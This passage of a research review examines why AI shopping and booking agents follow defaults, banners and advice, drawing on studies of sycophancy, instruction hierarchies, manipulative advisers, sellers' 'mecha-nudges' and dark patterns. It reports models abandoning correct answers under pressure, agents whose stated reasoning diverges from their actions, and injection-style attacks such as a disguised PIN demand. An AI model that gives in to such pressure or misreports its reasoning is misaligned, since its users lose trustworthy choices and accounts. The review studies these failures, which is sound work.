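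These results describe immediate answers, because the researchers switched reasoning off for the GPT models and told all seven models to return only their choice. More reasoning weakened the effect of defaults in the grocery store that Halimeh and colleagues built, so it might do the same here. The method also excludes Claude and Gemini, because it needs token probabilities that their providers did not expose.

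### Early and late suggestions

In the basket game, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% of late suggestions, and o3 Mini accepted only 7%, although it took early ones more often than people did. A model that obeyed every suggestion would take late ones as readily as early ones, so these two models were not treating every suggestion as an instruction.

Cherep and colleagues treat such differences as a sign of instability, writing that timing "does not change its value". Timing doesn't change what the basket contains, but a player who has already searched usually gains less by taking it.

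Suppose A prizes are worth 19 points and B prizes 11. A player usually uses 10 points in total to open the A cells of five baskets, then takes the basket with the most A prizes. That basket is worth about 189 points by the bell curve used earlier, or 179 after subtracting the 10 points. Now suppose a message shows a sixth basket with 8 A prizes, which is worth about 205 points.

If the suggestion comes early, taking the suggested basket at once earns 26 points more than the usual plan. If it comes late, the player already holds a basket worth 189 points on average, so switching gains only 16. The 10-point difference is what the player spent on searching. In about a third of games, the player will already have found a basket with at least 8 A prizes and should turn the late suggestion down.

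The same calculation can cover every possible suggestion in this game. Taking an early suggestion at once beats the usual plan between a fifth and a quarter of the time, but switching to a late one helps only about one time in seven. A player who searches less thoroughly has a worse basket and so should switch more often.

The low switching rates of o3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore be closer to good play than the rates of the many models that switched more often than people did. o3 Mini's mistake was more likely accepting so many early suggestions than refusing so many late ones.

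Compliance could still explain why models accept early suggestions, if a model obeys a suggestion only when it hasn't yet made its own choice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. In five families of open models, the training that follows pretraining made models hold their answers much more firmly. It also made them abandon a stated answer when a user objected, at a rate unrelated to how firmly they held it. A late suggestion offers another basket without objecting to the model's choice, so the model might keep its choice instead of abandoning it. Nobody has tested this in the basket game, but adding "I think your choice is wrong" to some late suggestions would be an easy way to do so.

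### Declining the offer and taking the basket

Gemini 1.5 Pro is a different kind of exception because it often declined the default and then chose the same basket anyway. It would have accepted the offer if it had treated it as an order, so an offer can influence a model that doesn't treat it as one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores make its behavior look less strange. The instructions said how the game picked the default, so a model could decline it, open a cell or two as a check and then take the same basket anyway. In the preprint, Gemini averaged 175.6 points with a default, about 4 fewer than the models that accepted every time, and 4 points is the deduction for opening two cells. This comparison is rough because the average includes trials with human examples, in which Gemini sometimes accepted, but it is consistent with Gemini using the default as information.

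### What instruction tuning changes

If instruction tuning causes compliance, base models should be less compliant than the tuned models built from them. The closest published comparisons concern other biases.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral on three biases known from research on people. The score for each bias was how much more often a model chose a target option when the prompt contained the feature that triggers the bias than in neutral control prompts. The certainty effect, a preference for a sure prize over a risky one with a higher expected value, rose from 0.00 in the original GPT-3 to 0.67 in its most heavily tuned version, and from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, also rose in all three families.

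The decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more popular, is the most relevant to shopping agents. The results were mixed. When the decoy was meant to favour the cheaper product, the score rose from −0.15 to 0.20 in T5 but only from −0.05 to −0.03 in Mistral.

None of these prompts recommended an option, so they can't show that tuning makes models follow recommendations. The base models' low scores also may not mean that they resist the bias, because a model that doesn't understand the question and picks lotteries at random would have a certainty score of zero too.

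Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model, including status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models tuned on the same data. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. The difference is clear, but neither grouping separates the models well.

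The two studies are compatible. The 2025 experiment tested whether the choice of instruction data matters, but both datasets teach a model to follow its prompt. If every kind of instruction tuning increases compliance by about the same amount, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Tuning doesn't strengthen every bias, though. In OLMo, the certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) gives later training a larger role. It compares which questions models give way on when they share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. A model's own checkpoint from preference training, which teaches it to favour some answers over others, predicted most of the questions the model gave way on. A model trained differently from the same base predicted them much less well, and the base model was the worst predictor. Pretraining may therefore influence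 which kinds of bias a model has, while later training determines which questions it gives way on.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that even before any tuning, base models treat a claim as evidence and weigh it by who makes it. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) also found that four base models gave some sources of text more weight than others, but it attributes the tuned models' strong tendency to believe false information in a user's message to instruction tuning. The default lines in the experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues were also in the user's message.

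### Inside the models

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines the effect of instruction tuning inside Llama 3.1 8B. The model's attention heads are components that move information from one part of the text to another. Some early heads carry a stated opinion forward, while other heads retrieve the model's own answer. The researchers measured how much each head affected the model's preference between the stated opinion and its own answer, before and after tuning.

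The attention heads that carry an opinion already had an effect in the base model. Among the ten strongest in the tuned model, the average effect rose from 0.051 before tuning to 0.116 after it. Tuning hardly changed the heads that retrieve answers. This fits the compliance explanation, in which tuning gives the text in the prompt more influence but leaves the model's knowledge the same.

The doubling probably overstates the typical change, because the ten heads that are strongest after tuning will tend to be those that grew the most. Across all the early heads, the fitted slope was 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third.

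To compare the two versions fairly, the researchers stated the wrong answer as fact, without attributing it to a user. This makes the experiment more relevant to banners and defaults than most work on sycophancy is. But a false statement differs from a suggested option, and a model might discount one without discounting the other.

A similar method could detect when a default influences an agent, for example by flagging purchases where a preselected option mattered. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compares the probability of an answer with and without a hint pointing to it, much as default pull is calculated. It uses the comparison to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe then looks for the hint's influence in a single run, without a second run that leaves the hint out. In a shop, this method would not show whether the agent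 had obeyed the preselection, trusted it or merely noticed it.

### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers already train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives the developer's system message more authority than the user's message, and the user's message more authority than text from tools, such as a web page. An agent trained this way should ignore a page that tells it to forward the traveller's passwords. It might also learn that a banner has no authority over its choice of room.

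The published tests concern conflicts between instructions. One example in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for instruction hierarchies, is a demand for a secret PIN disguised as a system instruction with a priority of 1,000. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tests models on tasks with contradictory instructions hidden in the surrounding text, and they perform much worse on these tasks. The paper's best training method for them raised a Qwen model's score to 70.7, but a Llama model's to only 15.2.

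Neither result shows how agents respond to a mere suggestion. If a traveller says "Book me a room in Lisbon for under 120 euros" and the site has preselected one for 110 euros, the agent can accept that room and still follow the instruction. Halimeh and colleagues draw a related distinction between hostile instructions hidden in a page and nudges, which are an ordinary part of online shops. Because a ticked box isn't an attack, a defence that looks for attacks isn't designed to catch it.

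A text's formal rank may also matter less than how authoritative it sounds. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to signs of authority and expertise than to the official order of priority. A banner that reads "Recommended by our travel experts" might therefore still influence a model trained to give web pages the lowest priority.

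If the training did generalise to suggestions, it could also go too far. An agent that gave no weight to anything on a web page would resist a badly chosen default, but it would also ignore a warning that the cheaper room faces a building site. Researchers could test for this by putting good and bad suggestions in a tool's output and comparing how often the same model accepts each kind before and after hierarchy training. The model will reject more of both kinds if it has only learned to give web pages less weight, but mainly the bad ones if it has learned to check suggestions before following them.

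## Whether agents read a default as a recommendation

According to the implied-recommendation explanation, an agent that keeps a preselected room may be trusting whoever selected the room rather than obeying anyone. That trust is sensible unless the default carries no information.

People seldom preselect an option for no reason. A hotel ticks the breakfast box because most guests want breakfast, or because breakfast is profitable. The argument for reading a default as a recommendation also assumes that the reason relates to the chooser's good, and that the person who set the default knows something the agent doesn't, such as what earlier guests complained about. On this argument, the agent should count the default in the option's favour unless someone has told it otherwise.

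In the basket game, a model could infer that the suggested baskets were chosen for a reason, because it wasn't told they were random. A banner on a booking site usually is there for a reason, though the reason may be the site's commission.

### How much a suggestion should count

Suppose a traveller would be best served by one of five rooms, and the agent has no idea which, so each has a 20% chance. The site then suggests one of them. The chance that this room is the best is now

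P(best | suggested) = hq + (1 − h)r

Here *h* is the probability that the suggester is honest, meaning it tries to pick the best room for the traveller. An honest suggester succeeds with probability *q*, which measures its competence. A suggester with other aims picks the best room anyway with probability *r*. The figures below are invented.

| Who suggests the room | h | q | r | Chance that the suggested room is best | Chance for each other room |
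|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's employer | 95% | 70% | 20% | 67.5% | 8% |
| A typical booking site | 60% | 70% | 10% | 46% | 13.5% |
| A random draw | 0% | – | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A site that promotes its highest commission | 0% | – | 10% | 10% | 22.5% |

An agent that can learn nothing else should take the typical site's suggestion, even if it is quite cynical, because with these values of *q* and *r* the suggested room is the best choice as long as *h* is above one in six.

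Usually, though, the agent can look at the other rooms. Suppose it finds one that faces away from the street, as do 80% of the rooms that turn out to suit a traveller best but only 20% of the rest. This finding favours the other room by 4 to 1. The typical site's suggestion favours the suggested room by 46 to 13.5, or about 3.4 to 1, so the agent should narrowly prefer to switch. If the employer had made the suggestion, the odds would be about 8 to 1 in favour of the suggested room, and the agent should stay. If the room had been drawn at random, the agent should clearly switch.

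An agent that reads a default as a recommendation will accept many suggestions, but it will accept fewer when it has good evidence of its own or reason to doubt the source. If an agent keeps 95% of preselected rooms regardless of what it knows about them or who selected them, reading the default as a recommendation is a poor explanation for its behavior.

### What people infer from defaults

People do read defaults as recommendations. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and concluded that defaults work partly because they reveal what policymakers think. A later paper, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, repeated three of these experiments with 602 Americans and got the same results. People who were more willing to donate their organs were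 also more likely to think that donation should be the default, so a default carries some information about the person who sets it. When participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen, they drew conclusions about what the policymaker wanted people to do.

The replication also included a group that saw no default, and these participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitude. To people, a default of not enrolling seemed more like having no default than a default of enrolling did. By analogy, an agent may infer more from a pre-ticked insurance box than from an empty one, even though both are defaults.

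A person can draw a conclusion about a policymaker without acting on it. The best evidence that such conclusions do affect choices comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. When people chose between two options, making one the default raised its share by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with making people opt in to it. The effect was larger when people would see the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, and also when they would see it as the status quo.

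This was a comparison between studies, so other differences between them could account for some of the pattern. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. People in the basket game moved by more than the average across these studies, perhaps because the default there came with an explicit recommendation.

If people treat defaults as evidence, they should trust a default less when the person who set it wants something different from what they want. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025), in *Communicating through Defaults*, tested this in a laboratory experiment where some participants set defaults for others. The defaults were more informative when the two sides' interests were more closely aligned. Whether people accepted them depended on that alignment and on how good their own information was, the same two factors that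 matter in the example of the five rooms. In a representative survey, consumers commonly said they see defaults as strategic.

A second experiment, by Altmann and colleagues, showed that people followed defaults more often than equally informative advice. If people were only extracting information, they should have followed both equally often, so defaults must also attract them for another reason, perhaps because keeping one takes less effort.

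Time pressure also seems to matter more than it would if people were only inferring a recommendation from the default. In *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults that favoured acting had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. A recommendation is just as informative after a minute, although people with more time may find their own reasons that outweigh it. Steffel and colleagues found no such weakening when they made people wait, so the evidence on time is mixed.

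People also may not set defaults as deliberately as the argument assumes. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), Margaret Neale and three colleagues tested the common assumption that people who want to influence others will use defaults to do it, and found it wrong. If even people with a strong view often neglect the default, many of the defaults an agent meets may be whatever the software came with. Those defaults belong in the table's third row, where a suggestion has no value as evidence.

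### Complying with an empty reason

People sometimes respond to something that merely resembles a reason. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), a researcher asked people about to use a copying machine whether she could go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to the bare request and 94% agreed when she added that she was in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

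With 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped. 
Just 24% of people agreed, the same as with no reason, compared with 42% when she said she was in a rush. People apparently examined the reason once agreeing would delay them longer. The percentages for the smaller request are rough because each group had only about 15 people.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users disagree with seven language models about exam questions, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. In some conversations, the user named a textbook without saying what it contained, and the model could not open it. Five of the seven models were more likely to give in when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed.

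It also made four models worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong, as measured by the d′ described earlier. This is odd because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have improved. These four models seem to have responded to the form of a citation, much as people at the copying machine responded to the word "because".

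The two strongest models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, did better, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9. The GPT-6 models also gave in less often to more strongly worded pressure, including claims of greater expertise and more specific citations. They were still among the five models that were more likely to concede when shown a citation, though the effect on GPT-6 Luna was small.

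In a separate experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule, however much expertise the user claimed, and they still helped at least 98% of verified users. One of the five was Llama 3.3, which had abandoned its correct answers 96 to 100% of the time when users pushed it. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 36% of the unverified conversations where the user claimed authority. Most models could evidently disregard a source's credentials when the instructions specified what counted as proof, but a shopping agent's instructions rarely include such a rule for banners.

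### Whether models discount an interested source

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested more directly whether models consider why somebody is recommending something. In their first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a picture. They could then revise their estimates after seeing another player's number, which was either offered as advice or was the player's real answer, seen in secret.

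Like people, both models moved further towards an answer they had spied than towards one offered as advice. They also moved further when the two players won together than when they competed. We would expect this pattern from a model that treats advice as evidence and takes the adviser's interests into account.

When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's answer in three of four cases, compared with about 35% for people. Wu and colleagues warn that reasoning may amplify trust. But the models' first guesses were right only 18 to 44% of the time, and the other player had easier pictures, so moving that far may have been good judgement.

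The second experiment concerned recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. The person recommending an option ranged from a stranger to someone very close, and stood to gain a different amount in each version. To say how far each recommendation should count, Wu and colleagues used a model from psychology in which the speaker cares about

λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

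λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. A listener who knows roughly what λ is and what the speaker stands to gain can work out how good the option probably is. It is a more detailed version of *h* in the example of the five rooms.

The researchers asked each language model how much it trusted each speaker and how strong each incentive was, then compared its opinion of the option with what an ideal listener would conclude from those answers. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reasoning models had lower correlations, about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when it was assisting a user who had received it, a role closer to an agent's.

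These high scores probably overstate the models' ability. Each model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and incentive in one conversation, which makes it obvious that the speaker and the incentive are supposed to matter. By contrast, an agent on a booking site sees one banner and has nothing to compare it with.

The third experiment was closer to that situation. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models how good each product was, how much they trusted the channel, and how much the channel gained. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31.

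A correlation can't show that the models believed the advertisements. Every segment was a paid promotion, so the incentives probably varied much less than in the invented cases, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the listener reasons just as well. A model that distrusted all 300 segments equally would also score near zero. The improvement after a one-sentence reminder is better evidence, because it suggests the models could take motives into account but often didn't unprompted.

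### Advisers who lie

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how misplaced trust affects an agent's choices in six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agent suggestions meant to help in some runs and mislead in others.

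The researchers also tried two remedies. The first was to warn the agent in its instructions that the recommendation could be "helpful or manipulative" and that it should follow the recommendation only if it believed it was correct. In the second, which they call a vigilance harness, the model answers three questions in separate conversations: what the adviser wants, how good the recommended action is, and what the model would do without advice. A formula then combines the answers.

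The table shows the share of tasks solved, calculated from the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report. The figures are approximate because there were only 24 tasks.

| | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Adviser, no remedy | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Adviser and warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Adviser and harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |

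Whether the agents were wrong to listen depends on how many advisers are honest. By these figures, listening without any remedy beats having no adviser if more than about two thirds of advisers are helpful. An agent would have been reasonable to assume that most advice is well meant, and that assumption hurt it only where the researchers had arranged for the adviser to lie.

The warning is the closest thing here to telling an agent that a suggestion may be worthless. It improved results by 18 points with a misleading adviser but lowered them by 16 points with a helpful one, so the agents gained almost nothing on average. The warning seems to have reduced their trust in all advice more than it improved their judgment of it. Basta and colleagues found much the same when they told models to change an answer only on evidence that survived re-checking. When users claimed authority, this instruction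 reduced Llama 3.3's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced its acceptance of correct ones from 99% to 38%.

The harness works better partly because it makes agents ignore the adviser. Under its formula, an agent follows advice that conflicts with its own choice only if the adviser's estimated usefulness exceeds the agent's success rate. If an agent solves 71% of tasks alone and starts out neutral about the adviser, a single piece of conflicting advice has to score above about 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1 for the agent to follow it.

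Robinson and colleagues attribute the agents' mistakes to naive trust. Their main evidence is that the agents could rate the advice properly when asked. The agents' ratings averaged −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. But this doesn't fit the implied-recommendation explanation well, because an agent that gave the adviser too much credit should also have rated the adviser's bad suggestions too highly. An agent that rated suggestions as harmful and took them anyway may not have evaluated them until asked, which is closer to the no-comparison explanation.

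### Sources that pick at random

Advice from a random source is less useful than advice from a dishonest one, which at least shows an agent what to avoid. None of the experiments by Wu, Robinson, Basta and their colleagues included a source that picked at random. The models in the basket and resource games never learned that a suggestion or default was arbitrary.

Therefore, none of this work tests the explanation directly, and the evidence we have is indirect. In the resource game, for instance, attributing a number to the system did not influence agents more than calling it "pre-filled".

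Telling agents that a default was chosen at random might also fail to remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65, though people had no reason to treat the wheel's number as advice. If agents kept a default that they knew was random, and had no reason to prefer the option itself, an implied recommendation couldn't explain why.

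### Sellers who write for agents

The argument from implied recommendation depends on how many suggestions are well meant, and that can change once sellers know that agents are reading. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of such a change on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They define a "mecha-nudge" as a change in presentation that influences AI agents without making the choice harder for people. For example, a seller might add the words "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A person already reading the reviews learns little from this, but an agent may be more likely to pick the product. A similar label strongly influenced the agents in the simulated grocery store.

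They took more than six million listings, about a million of which predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product. They then trained another model to predict these decisions, once with the listing's text and once without. The amount of usable information the text contains about the agent's decision is how much seeing the text improves the prediction, measured in bits.

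Listings from after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more information about the agent's decision than earlier ones. This means the predictor gave the agent's actual decision a probability about a tenth higher, for example 87% instead of 79%. In a later version of the paper, Frey and Ethayarajh put the rise at over 40% of the largest possible increase, and report that a study found little or no change in how informative the listings were to human participants.

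Sellers' use of AI to polish their prose doesn't seem to explain the rise. When the researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings without changing the facts, the figure went up by only 0.018 bits. The figure didn't change in drug labels, which regulatory specialists write to a fixed template, or in categories such as art and collectibles, where buyers may dislike signs of AI. It fell during the year after ChatGPT's release and climbed again after late 2024, when ChatGPT became able to search live listings.

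This is weaker evidence of manipulation than it first appears. Frey and Ethayarajh don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and they acknowledge that many sellers may only have copied successful competitors. Their measure also captures how predictable the agent's decision is, whether or not it buys. For example, the word "junk" made decisions more predictable, but the agent selected only 27% of the listings that contained it. A seller who honestly described a chair as broken would also raise the measure.

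The study does show that the text agents read has changed in ways that bear on their decisions. If some of that change comes from sellers learning which phrases agents favor, those phrases become weaker evidence as more sellers use them. Anyone can type "high customer satisfaction", so an agent has to open the reviews to find out whether customers were satisfied.

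## Whether agents fail to consult the principal's interests

An agent can check every claim a shop makes and still buy the wrong kettle if it ignores what its principal wants. Three failures could lead to that purchase.

With a *missing goal*, the principal doesn't say in the request what they want, so the agent has to guess. With an *unused goal*, the principal asks for a quiet kettle, but the agent compares kettles by price and rating instead. With an *outweighed goal*, the agent looks for a quiet kettle and finds one, but buys a noisy one because the shop has preselected it.

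An agent neglects the principal's interests in the strict sense only when it has the principal's goal but doesn't use it. If the goal is missing, the principal is largely responsible. If the goal is outweighed, the agent has judged the kettles by the right standard but given the preselection too much weight, as the compliance and implied-recommendation explanations predict.

Control trials, in which nothing is preselected, help to separate the failures. As in the invented booking experiment, an agent that doesn't use the goal chooses badly even in these trials. If the default merely outweighs the goal, the agent will buy quiet kettles in control trials, and it should also refuse a preselected kettle if it is loud enough. An agent that chooses well in control trials but keeps every preselected kettle, however loud, seems to drop the goal whenever the shop preselects something.

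The basket game's instructions tell the player to get as many points as possible, so the goal isn't missing. GPT-4o Mini pursued that goal poorly even without a suggestion, while GPT-4o played as well as people until early suggestions appeared. Those suggestions either outweighed the goal or caused GPT-4o to stop using it. To find out which, researchers would have to sort its acceptances by how many points each suggested basket was worth.

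### Shopping with no stated preference

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. Cherep, Maes, Singh and three colleagues built a testbed called ABxLab, which changes web pages before an agent sees them. The agent had two products from the same category open in separate tabs and was asked to "add the best product from the open tabs to the shopping cart". The request didn't say who the product was for or what would make it the best. The agent could only click, type and move around the site, so it couldn't ask for these details.

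The researchers used 50 pairs of products at a time. In the first version, prices could differ by up to 50% and customer ratings by up to 10 points out of 100. They then chose pairs with equal ratings, and finally made the prices of those pairs equal too. Each pair appeared without a nudge and with each of ten nudges, which were sentences placed under the title of one product or the other. One called the product a best seller, another said it was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site, and a third offered free shipping. Two were negative, such as a warning that the product couldn't be returned, and counted as nudges towards the other product.

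The table shows the effect of the nudges in percentage points.

| Chooser | Prices and ratings differ | Ratings equal | Prices and ratings equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −4.0 | 1.9 | 11.8 |
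| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 17 models | 14.8 | 20.2 | 32.3 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

These figures must measure the gap between how often an agent bought the nudged product and how often it bought the other, which makes them larger than increases over control trials would be. Each product in a pair received the nudge equally often, so the average starting point is 50% and a nudge could add at most 50 points, less than GPT-4o's 62.1. A gap of 62.1 means GPT-4o bought the nudged product about 81% of the time and the other about 19%. On this scale, the preselected products in the simulated grocery store would score between 72 and 84.

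Without a stated preference, most agents apparently chose by customer rating. o4 Mini showed an 81-point gap in favour of the higher-rated product. When ratings were equal, price became the main factor, and o3's gap in favour of the cheaper product rose from 15 points to 83. The nudges had their largest average effect when neither price nor rating distinguished the products, which fits the tie-breaking described earlier. GPT-5 and o3 follow this pattern closely. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit it less well, since the nudges produced gaps of at least 30 points even when prices and ratings gave them another basis for choosing.

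Nudges can have little effect on an agent even when its judgement is poor. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored them because it bought the first product it viewed about 96% of the time.

None of this shows that anybody would have been worse off. If two headphones have the same price and rating, choosing the ones that Wirecutter recommends is sensible, and the sentence stating that recommendation had the largest effect of the ten. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a better test of whether the agents considered the buyer, because most people can use a second packet of cheese but not a second video projector. With prices and ratings equal, the offer produced a gap of 58 points for consumable products and 49 for durable ones, so the agents made only a small allowance for the difference. Still, a free second projector does no harm and is a good enough reason to choose between two otherwise equal offers.

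### The comparison with people

Thirty people together made the same 1,500 choices, but only in the version where prices and ratings differed. Their 9.9 points therefore shouldn't be compared with GPT-4o's 62.1, which comes from a different version. In the version people completed, nine of the 17 models responded to nudges less than people did, so the researchers' claim that agents are more susceptible than people on every measured dimension is wrong for those nine.

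Agents and people differed more clearly in how they used prices and ratings. People favoured the higher-rated product by 5 points and the cheaper one by 9.4, and neither effect was statistically significant. People have their own tastes, whereas an agent shopping for no particular person has only the information on the page. Thirty shoppers who disagree about headphones will produce small average effects even if each has a strong preference.

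### What a stated preference changed

The researchers then gave six of the models a sentence about the user. One version read "The user is on a tight budget", and another said that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations.

The sentences had very large effects, and the researchers compare them to switches. When a sentence said the user distrusted experts, the nudge lost almost all its influence, while prices and ratings kept theirs. When it said the user valued expert recommendations, the agents followed the nudge almost every time and mostly stopped responding to price and rating. The sentences about budgets and ratings worked the same way.

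These results count against the idea that agents generally disregard their principal's interests. Much of the apparent neglect in a shop with no stated preference may occur because the agent was not given a goal.

But applying a preference as a hard rule can also serve the principal badly. Suppose one kettle costs $30 and is rated 92, and another costs $29 and is rated 84. Someone on a tight budget might gladly pay the extra dollar, but an agent that takes a tight budget to mean "always buy the cheapest" will choose the worse kettle. A separate experiment without user profiles also suggests that agents treat price this way. Once one product was clearly cheaper, widening the price gap had little further effect on their choices.

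The wording of the profiles may explain some of this. If a request mentions only the user's budget, a reasonable listener will assume that the budget matters a great deal. A better test would mention several facts about the user and vary the price difference, to see whether the agent ever treats a saving as too small to matter.

As with the request for a quiet room, the agents may simply have followed an instruction. The sentence about distrusting experts is nearly an instruction to disregard a banner that cites them. The sentence about a tight budget is closer to an interest, but the agent only has to compare two printed prices. A shopper who mentions that she lost her job last month probably has the same interest in saving money, and an agent that consults her interests should infer that.

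### Values that an agent has to interpret

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested something closer to this. They built copies of six websites for shopping, travel, restaurants and housing, and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator.

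Some requests gave a user called Sarah a preference, such as vegan products or saving money, which an agent could often satisfy with a filter. Others named a broad value and defined it. Tradition, for instance, was defined as respect for cultural, religious and family customs. No website has a filter for that, so the agent had to decide what a traditional coffee shop would be. A third group of requests included neither. The researchers analysed 427 runs that reached the final page, of which 220 had a value, 152 a preference and 55 neither.

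The values did influence the agents. In one run, DeepSeek reasoned that it should look for family-owned or long-established cafes because Sarah valued tradition, then searched the descriptions for signs of ownership. Some agents stated the same intention but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Others wrote about the environment and then bought the item with the larger discount. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call this mismatch a "reasoning-action gap".

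The gap may exist because other considerations outweighed the goal, or because the agent never used the goal at all. The request had just named Sarah's value, so an agent could repeat it without using it to compare anything. The experiments with planted hints showed that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what determined its choice.

When buying headphones for Sarah, who is frugal, agents consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge. They justified the choice as frugal, even though comparable pairs without a badge cost less. The agents may have been trying to save her money but taken the badge as a sign of a low price, which they could have checked on the same page. A shop can exploit this mistake by putting a badge on an expensive product.

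Agents also tended to take fewer steps on tasks with promotional badges. When the request included a value, GPT-4o averaged 5.9 steps on tasks without badges and 2.6 on tasks with them. The averages were 5.4 and 3.1 for DeepSeek, and 6.4 and 3.4 for Claude. Operator's drop was smaller and not statistically significant. The badges appeared in only six of the 14 tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, although the difference remained when the researchers controlled for task type.

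Runs that matched the user's value were about 1.8 steps longer than those that went against it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report a fairly strong relationship, with an effect size of 0.13. However, their test statistic implies an effect size of 0.03, meaning that how well a run matched the value accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its length.

In the runs that gave agents neither a value nor a preference to guide them, they tended to buy cheap or popular products. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40% on offer. Each of these figures rests on about four purchases, since there were four agents and one task per product, but they agree with the much larger ABxLab experiments, where agents also preferred cheaper products.

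### Preselected extras

People who ask an agent to buy headphones rarely add that they don't want a protection plan. A preselected plan therefore tests whether the agent can infer an unstated interest, and the plan's price is the cost of getting it wrong.

*SusBench* (2025), a test of deceptive designs on shopping sites, adds three boxes to a product page, offering protection for $19.99 a year, protection for $9.99 a year, or none. The most expensive box is already ticked, so an agent that clicks "Add to cart" without changing it commits its principal to $19.99 a year. Offering two prices is useful because an agent that switches to the $9.99 plan has evidently noticed the cost without asking whether the principal wants a plan.

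*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) uses 16 deceptive designs. In one, the agent has to untick a box for advertising before confirming a subscription. In another, it has to choose a basic plan although the page displays the premium plan more prominently. Keeping the premium plan costs the principal money, while leaving the advertising box ticked only takes some of their privacy and attention, which is harder to measure.

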